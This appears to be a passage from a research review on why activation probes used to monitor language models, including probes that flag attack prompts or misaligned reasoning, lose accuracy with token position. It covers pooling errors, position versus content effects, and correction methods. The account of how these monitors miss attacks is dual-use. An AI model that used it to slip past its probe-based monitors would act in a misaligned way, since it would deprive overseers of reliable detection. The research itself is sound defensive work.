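Training on long prompts gave the lowest error of any probe, 2.38%, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues compare this with 2.53% for a design found by AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to search for better programs. That probe was trained only on short prompts, but the search used long prompts to choose between designs. The windowed attention probe, with an error of 2.50%, is a cleaner comparison. The differences between the best designs trained on short prompts are not statistically significant.

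The two linear probes provide the best evidence on why the designs trained on short prompts fail. Both average scores over tokens during training but pool them differently in use. Taking the maximum of a moving average instead of the mean reduced the share of attacks missed in long prompts from 99.13% to 1.73%. The learned weights therefore still respond to attacks in very long prompts. Each probe has its own threshold, but both flag about 1% of short harmless prompts, so a more lenient threshold is unlikely to explain the difference.

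Attacks placed at the start of a prompt are also evidence that pooling causes the errors. If Gemini uses a causal mask, the code after such an attack cannot change the activations of the attack's tokens, so they are the same as in a short prompt. The mean-pooled probe missed over 99% of attacks in long prompts, so unless almost none of the test attacks were at the start, it must have missed many whose activations had not drifted.

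The attention-weighted mean also dilutes the signal. Among 900,000 tokens, even a token whose attention score is 8.3 higher than all the others gets less than 0.5% of the weight. Kramár and colleagues write that a probe with this design flags too many harmless long prompts, but in their results it flags none of them and misses 87.88% of the attacks. Training on long prompts corrects most of the misses, perhaps because the probe learns to concentrate its attention more or adapts to late activations.

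Drift isn't needed to explain the false positives either. Using the maximum of a moving average, the linear probe flagged 1.01% of short harmless prompts and 13.55% of long ones. The chance of flagging a long prompt was therefore about the same as the chance of flagging at least one of 14 independent short prompts. A prompt of 900,000 tokens probably contains much more text than 14 short prompts.

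The study therefore mainly demonstrates a fault in pooling and does not isolate activation drift. Kramár and colleagues do not report results by the attack's position in the prompt. Comparing attacks at the start and end under maximum pooling would help isolate drift, because only the later attacks' activations can have drifted. The linear probe's 1.73% miss rate makes a severe loss of detection at late positions unlikely, but a moderate downward shift in scores could go unnoticed if most attacks score far above the threshold.

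### Probes tested at different positions

The closest test with matched content used models that describe images. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied seven ways to detect objects that a caption mentions but the image does not contain. None of the seven is a trained linear probe, though two use the cosine similarity between activations for the object's name and for parts of the image.

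These errors are more common late in a caption, so position alone detects them well. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position had an AUROC of 0.832, compared with 0.834 for the best of the seven detectors. To test whether the detectors respond to position, Chen and colleagues took objects from the fifth sentence onwards and either removed the earlier sentences or replaced them with text unrelated to the image. Both changes take away the original content, but only removal moves the object much closer to the start.

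Removal lowered the error scores of the two cosine detectors and of two detectors based on attention weights, but not those of the other three. After accounting for the effect of replacement, Chen and colleagues attribute about 20% of the decrease to position for one cosine detector and 67% for the other, and 93% and 98% for the two attention-based detectors.

This is good evidence that a cosine readout can change with position when the object and image stay the same. The exact shares are less certain, because the replacement text's own content may affect the scores. The experiment does not show whether the change came from the activations' norm, their mean offset or their relation to the image.

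A detector that relies on position can fail when the usual order changes. Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, which moved many errors to the start of the caption. The two attention-based detectors then performed close to chance.

Other studies find that probes become less accurate as a model generates text, but the content changes along with the position. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified the sentiment of film reviews with 87.4% accuracy at the prompt and 75.4% at the twentieth generated token, though the generated words need not express the review's sentiment. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a smaller decline for hallucination probes in Qwen2.5-7B, from an AUROC of 0.630 just before the answer to 0.601 four tokens later.

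The pattern of errors can sometimes rule out a simple shift. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) studies models that reason in a series of vectors instead of words, and tests probes for misaligned reasoning at six successive steps. Of 1,000 misaligned examples, the probes detected 887 at the first step and 563 at the sixth. They correctly classified 906 of 1,000 baseline examples at the first step and 917 at the sixth.

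If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a downward shift large enough to cause the missed detections would have raised the number of correct baseline classifications to about 991. The study concludes that the misaligned activations become more like the baseline ones, which would be a change in content rather than a general drift.

Some tests find little or no decline. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses one probe to predict the type of the innermost open bracket and another to predict the nesting depth. The bracket probe was almost perfect until the end of the sequence, where it fell to 97.1%. The depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.45 with the true depth, with no trend over position. However, a nearly perfect probe may have enough margin to stay accurate despite a shift, and correlations at a single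 position are insensitive to shifts and changes of scale.

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) also reports no loss in performance on longer texts. Its detector was trained on sequences of up to about 1,200 tokens and tested on sequences of up to about 2,700, and its AUROC was highest for the longest group. The result may not apply to linear probes because the detector is a graph network. In addition, an AUROC calculated among texts of similar length would barely change under a shift common to all of them.

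Probes that predict token position can fail abruptly. *SWAN-GPT* (2025) trained such probes on different ranges of positions in NoPE models. The probes extrapolated well up to the end of the model's trained window, but all failed beyond it. The model's own position information probably breaks down there, so this result is only weak evidence about whether a probe for a topic or an intention would also fail.

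*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) placed a target at 11 points in a prompt and trained classifiers to recover its location using only the last token's activation, so it did not test how a probe performs on activations from different positions.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits a direction at the last token and applies it to every token. Taking the maximum of the scores worked less well than using the last token's score alone. The class means and spread may differ at earlier tokens, but the study did not fit a direction there. Taking the maximum could also have caused some of the drop in performance. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) also uses a single token position, by default the last, and lists the lack of tests at other positions as a known gap.

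## Separating position from content and correcting the drift

A late token differs from an early one in at least four ways, each of which can produce the same curve in a plot of probe scores against position. Its position index, the number that the position encoding uses, is higher. It can attend to more tokens. Those tokens carry content that may change how the model processes the current one, such as an instruction or a change of topic. Finally, documents have a typical layout, so early and late positions contain different kinds of text and token. A source file, for example, tends to open with a licence and import statements and continue with function bodies.

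Whether and how to correct the drift depends on its cause. Suppose a probe for harmful requests gives scores 0.5 higher at position 4,000 than at position 50. If the higher index or the number of attended tokens causes the difference, subtracting 0.5 at position 4,000 corrects the error. If earlier content causes it, the same subtraction would be wrong for a text with different earlier content. If harmful requests really are more common at late positions, the scores may need no correction.

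### One passage in five settings

The experiment in the table uses a 200-token passage, a fixed opening token and 4,000 tokens of unrelated filler. Using the same passage throughout keeps the kind of text constant.

| Setting | Index of opening token | Indices of passage | Visible before the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage at the start | 0 | 1–200 | Opening token |
| All indices shifted | 4,000 | 4,001–4,200 | Opening token |
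| Only the passage shifted | 0 | 4,001–4,200 | Opening token |
| After hidden filler | 0 | 4,001–4,200 | Opening token |
| After visible filler | 0 | 4,001–4,200 | Opening token and filler |

Shifting all position indices tests whether the starting index matters. Shifting only the passage's indices also increases its distance from the opening token, which is often the attention sink. In the hidden-filler setting, a mask stops the passage from attending to the filler at any layer. The passage then has the same indices and visible tokens as when only its indices are shifted, so its activations should be identical apart from rounding. Any larger difference suggests a mistake in the mask or the indices.

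Making the filler visible adds both attended tokens and content. To separate these, the researcher can compare several fillers of equal length. Suppose passages without the concept have an average score of 0 at the start and 0.1 when shifted without visible filler, then 0.5 after random tokens, 0.6 after encyclopedia articles and 1.3 after a conversation. Distance from the opening token accounts for 0.1. All three fillers add at least another 0.4, which probably comes from the larger number of attended tokens. The score after the conversation is 0.8 higher than after random tokens because of what the conversation contains.

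The experiment should include passages with and without the concept, to distinguish an overall shift in the scores from a change in the gap between the two classes. Comparing each passage with itself across settings makes the test more sensitive. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between settings, the average difference over 100 passages has a standard error of 0.045. With 100 different passages in each setting, the standard error would be 0.14.

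Yu and colleagues ran the closest existing test, on Mistral-7B, and found that changing the mask had a far larger effect than changing the indices. However, they tracked only one coordinate and did not test a probe.

### Why an equal shift changes nothing under RoPE

Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged. If R_m is RoPE's rotation for position m, the attention score between a query at m and a key at n therefore depends only on n − m:

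(R_m q)·(R_n k) = q·(R_{n−m} k).

Adding Δ to both indices leaves n − m the same. At 0.1 radians per token, positions 3 and 5 have angles of 0.3 and 0.5. After both positions shift by 1,000 tokens, the angles are 100.3 and 100.5, and the difference is still 0.2 radians.

RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream, so the first layer receives the same input with or without the shift and produces the same output. The same is then true of each later layer, so the whole activation stays the same throughout the model, provided that the shift does not change the rotation speeds.

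*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compares predictions on sequences of 512 tokens when position indices start at 0 and when they start at 16, 64 or 256. In models with absolute position embeddings, the shift changed the most likely next token at 14.0% to 87.4% of positions. In RoPE models, it changed the most likely token at no more than 0.038% of positions, always where the top two tokens were nearly tied. Repeating the runs at higher numerical precision confirmed that the changes in RoPE models came from rounding.

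Rounding errors can be larger in everyday use. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, found that shifting the position indices changed Llama-2-7B's attention weights in BFloat16, a common 16-bit number format, but not in 32-bit arithmetic. Most of the change came from the first token, whose attention scores differed more in longer sequences, so rounding error could be mistaken for drift. The separation experiment should therefore use 32-bit arithmetic.

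In a RoPE model, a null result from shifting every index rules out only the starting index as a cause. Position can still have an effect through the number of attended tokens and the distance to the opening token, which the shift does not change.

The test is more informative for models with learned position vectors. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) found that more than 70% of their test sentences had their lowest perplexity in GPT-2 when positions were not shifted. However, sentences rarely start at index 300 with no text before them in training, and this may explain some of the higher perplexity. Models that fill in masked words did significantly better when the opening token kept its original index, so it is worth testing shifts both with and without moving that token.

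### Factuality readings over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, give the clearest example of a readout that changes over a text because of the content. They fitted a linear probe to activations of Gemma 3 27B at the answer token, "Yes" or "No", to predict whether the answer was factually correct. The training questions covered basic science and similar facts. Half of the answers to each question set were "Yes", so the answer word alone did not predict the label.

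An early version of the probe gave reversed readings when the prompt set up an "opposite day" with examples of false answers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added such prompts to the training data, so that the probe would respond to factuality and not to the answer the prompt called for. They then replayed prewritten conversations and, after successive turns, tested one set of questions about generic facts and another about the conversation's topic.

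In one conversation the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it makes claims about chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The probe's readings for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both. For questions about the topic they reversed, so that incorrect answers scored as more factual than correct ones. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Empty context, accuracy (%) | After consciousness conversation (%) | After chakra conversation (%) |
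|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

A mean offset cannot explain the reversals. The team measured the gap between the scores of a question's correct and incorrect answers, both read at the same point in the conversation. An offset adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels out of the gap. Multiplying every activation by the same positive factor changes the size of the gap but not its sign, so it cannot explain the reversals either.

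A rotation of the concept direction could reverse the gap, but a rotation caused by position alone should also affect generic questions, since they follow the same conversation and have about the same index and number of attended tokens. In another test, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Position only increases along a text, so it cannot produce this pattern by itself.

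Adding length had much less effect when the model did not have a similar role. Readings hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, even though the prompt asked for ten pages. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model. At the end of the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers partly undid the reversal.

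Position could still have a smaller effect. In the consciousness conversation, scores for all answers moved somewhat towards "non-factual". A mean offset along the probe's weights would produce such a shift, but content could too. The gap in the generic readings also shrank after the exchange in which the model criticized itself. The separation experiment could test for a position effect by replacing the conversation with unrelated filler of equal length.

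The results also come from only a few conversations. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change. Still, the results show a limit of correcting for position alone. Such a correction adjusts generic and topic questions equally, so it cannot repair one set without disturbing the other.

### Template tokens and content tokens

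The kind of token can matter even when position barely changes. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to distinguish short-term from long-term choices. The researchers first read activations at the last token of the prompt, a newline that the chat template adds to every prompt, and then at the last token of the choice, about five tokens earlier.

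The best probe's accuracy rose from about 93% to 99.2%. The steering vector, which is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of choice, grew in length from 2.62 to 30.30. A shift of five tokens barely changes the position index or the number of attended tokens, so the kind of token is the likely cause. Comparing content tokens early in a text with a template token at its end could make this effect look like drift.

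The gain in accuracy is less certain than it looks, because only 120 of the 600 prompts were held out, so 99.2% corresponds to one error and 93% to about eight. A probe with 93% accuracy shows that the newline also carries the preference, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the earlier vector "essentially normalized noise". The vector's length is a separate matter, since it also depends on how large activations are at each kind of token.

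Other concepts may vary less between tokens. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares probes trained at several template tokens around the end of the user's turn. In middle to late layers, the probes point in essentially the same direction. In Gemma-3-27B, averaging over the task's content tokens instead gave visibly worse predictions. Even when the directions agree, the mean and spread of the scores may differ, so a threshold chosen at one token may not work at another.

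### Six corrections

If position shifts a readout, a researcher can correct the activations, the score or the training data. The corrections below apply to a copy of the activation that only the readout uses, so they don't change the model's computation. The last column of the table refers to tests on linear probes or concept cosines at different positions.

| Correction | Data needed | Fault it fixes | Fault it leaves | Test by position |
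|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the per-position mean | Unlabelled texts with comparable content at every position | Shift in the mean | Changes in scale, spread or concept direction | None known |
| Average the mean over bins | The same, but fewer texts | Slow shift in the mean | Drift within a bin | None known |
| Project out the positional subspace | Means at many positions | Shifts within the subspace | Shifts outside it, and loss of content inside it | None known |
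| Normalize each token | None | Growth of the whole activation | Mean offset | None known |
| Set a threshold for each position | Texts without the concept at every position | Shift or change of scale in the scores | Greater overlap between the classes | None known |
| Train across positions | Labelled examples at many positions | Weights that pick up drift | A concept direction that changes with position | Long prompts, with mixed causes |

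### Subtracting means

Let p̂_t be the estimated mean at position t and p̂_train the mean of the activations that trained the probe. The corrected activation is

h′_t = h_t − p̂_t + p̂_train.

Adding p̂_train keeps the corrected activations centred where the training activations were, so the probe's constant and threshold still apply. The correction lowers a linear probe's score by w·(p̂_t − p̂_train), the score shift derived for such probes, so it is enough to estimate one number per position. A cosine readout needs the whole mean vector, because the offset also affects the norm.

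Estimating the mean at each position requires no labels. Song and Zhong drew their sequences from the first 10,000 samples of each corpus, with at least a million tokens per corpus. The means need re-estimating after context extension because the offsets stretch along the sequence.

Subtracting the average at each position can remove content that varies with position. Suppose a probe for licence text gives it a score of 5, gives other text 0, and has a threshold of 2.5. In a collection of 6,000-token source files, 60% have a licence in the first 200 tokens, and licences are very rare elsewhere. The average score is then 3 at early positions, about 0 at later ones, and 0.1 overall. Subtraction lowers the score of early licence text from 5 to about 2, which is below the threshold, so the probe misses it.

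If the probe's training data covered all positions, subtracting the per-position mean and adding back the overall mean gives a licence at the start of a file a score of 2.1 and other text there a score of −2.9. A licence halfway through a file scores 5.1. Before the correction, the probe detected licences at the start of a file. It now misses all of them, and nearly all licences are at the start.

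Projecting out positional directions makes this failure worse. The average activations differ between positions mainly along the licence direction, so principal component analysis would return it as a positional direction. Projecting out the licence direction would give licences and other text the same score.

One remedy is to estimate the means on sequences that begin at random points in the files. Every position then has about the same mix of content, and the licence contributes equally to all the means. Sequences of random tokens also remove the effect of layout, but the offsets they give may not match those for ordinary text. Estimating the means only on text without the concept would also work if the rest of the content does not change with position.

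Some evidence supports subtracting a single overall mean from hidden states. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares language models' behaviour with the cosine similarities between their hidden states. Subtracting the mean before computing the cosines raised the average explained variance from 0.493 to 0.569 in a baseline analysis and from 0.503 to 0.587 in the full one. The comparison does not test whether subtracting a different mean at each position would help further.

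Binning replaces p̂_t with the average over a range of positions. If a coordinate rises evenly by 2 over 2,048 positions, 16 equal bins leave an error of at most about 0.06. The means change faster near the start, so bins that double in width work better there. Twelve such bins cover positions 16 to 65,535. Combining 100 neighbouring positions reduces sampling error less than using 100 times as many texts would, because errors at neighbouring positions are correlated.

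### Projection and normalization

Let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the positional subspace. Projection gives

h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − p̂_train).

Projecting out the positional subspace does not require the token's position, which is useful when a monitor receives activations without position labels. But it removes all variation within that subspace, including variation due to content. For example, if a concept direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the subspace, projection removes 9% of its squared length.

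Projecting out the drift can hurt a probe more than this. In the earlier example of a probe with weights (1, −0.8), the second coordinate cancels noise in the first but also carries the drift. Projecting out the second coordinate removes the drift but raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.6 to 1, while the concept still adds 2 to the score. The AUROC at a single position therefore falls from 0.991 to 0.921. Shifting the threshold instead would correct the drift and keep the AUROC at 0.991.

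The subspace also has to be fitted at the layer the probe reads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines five attention heads that write position back into the stream. For each head, two directions account for 97% to 98% of the positional output. The heads share some of these directions but not others, and they write position into directions that the model's position embedding does not use. A subspace fitted at the input would therefore miss part of the drift in later layers.

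Removing position information from the model itself is riskier than removing it from the copy of the activations that a readout uses. Yu and colleagues tested five models on questions about 20 documents. Scaling two positional coordinates instead of one lowered accuracy in every model, by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points, though accuracy stayed above that of the unmodified models.

Normalizing each token,

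h′ = h / ‖h‖,

needs no data, but it works best after subtracting the mean offset. In the earlier cosine example, where the offset grows from 3 to 9, normalizing alone lets the cosine fall from 0.286 to 0.182. Subtracting the offset first gives 0.316 at both positions. Reversing the order does not help, because the longer offset has already shrunk the concept component by the time the subtraction takes place.

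### Thresholds for each position

A position-specific threshold leaves the score as it is and reports the concept when

w·h_t + b > τ_t.

The researcher can set the threshold τ_t so that 0.1% of texts without the concept score above it at position t. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, raising the threshold from 3.09 to 3.59 fully corrects a shift of 0.5, and raising it to 6.18 corrects a doubling of the scores. Adjusting the threshold this way doesn't help when the concept direction turns by 60 degrees, because texts without the concept still score the same.

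Setting a threshold for a low false-positive rate requires many texts. If the target rate is 0.1%, only about one in 1,000 texts at a position exceeds the threshold. With 100,000 texts, about 100 exceed it, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. Grouping nearby positions into bins reduces the number of texts needed. The calibration texts must not contain the concept. If they did, and the concept were more common at late positions, the threshold there would be too high and real cases would be missed.

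### Training across positions

Instead of correcting a finished probe, a researcher can choose w and b to minimize

Σ_i Σ_t loss(w·h_{i,t} + b, y_i),

where h_{i,t} is the activation for example i after t tokens of filler and y_i is its label. Each example should appear at several positions, so that position does not predict the label. Even then, one set of weights cannot fully follow a concept direction that rotates along the sequence, and nothing guarantees that the probe will work past the longest training position.

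Training at a single position can generalize badly to others. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned four kinds of model with learned position vectors on three language tasks, using index shifts of 0, 100, 200 or 300. Performance fell when the shift in testing differed from the one in training. Training and testing with the same nonzero shift also gave worse results than using no shift, so the shifted positions themselves explain part of the drop. The fine-tuning changed the whole model, so these results are only indirect evidence about probes.

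For probes, the main evidence comes from Kramár and colleagues, whose attention-weighted probe missed far fewer attacks in long prompts when trained on both long and short prompts rather than on short ones alone. Its miss rate also fell from 9.98% to 9.40% on short attacks and from 35.91% to 29.34% on attacks spread over several turns, but rose from 2.40% to 3.33% on known jailbreaks. The study does not isolate drift, so these figures do not show how much of the gain comes from correcting it.

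Much of the 22-fold increase in training resources in that study came from handling activations for up to a million tokens per prompt, which did not fit in the accelerators' memory. Placing short labelled passages after shared filler could take far fewer resources. Under a causal mask, the filler's activations do not depend on what follows, so the model can process the filler once and reuse the stored keys and values. For 1,000 passages of 200 tokens after the same 4,000-token filler, the model would process 204,000 tokens instead of 4.2 million. The researcher also needs to keep only the passages' activations. Using many different fillers would keep the probe from adapting to the content of any one filler.

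The separation experiment can also test any of these corrections, using passages and fillers not used to fit them. A successful correction would give a passage about the same score whether it comes at the start or after unrelated filler, while preserving the gap in scores between passages with and without the concept. Both checks are needed because a projection that removes the concept altogether would also make the scores agree across positions.
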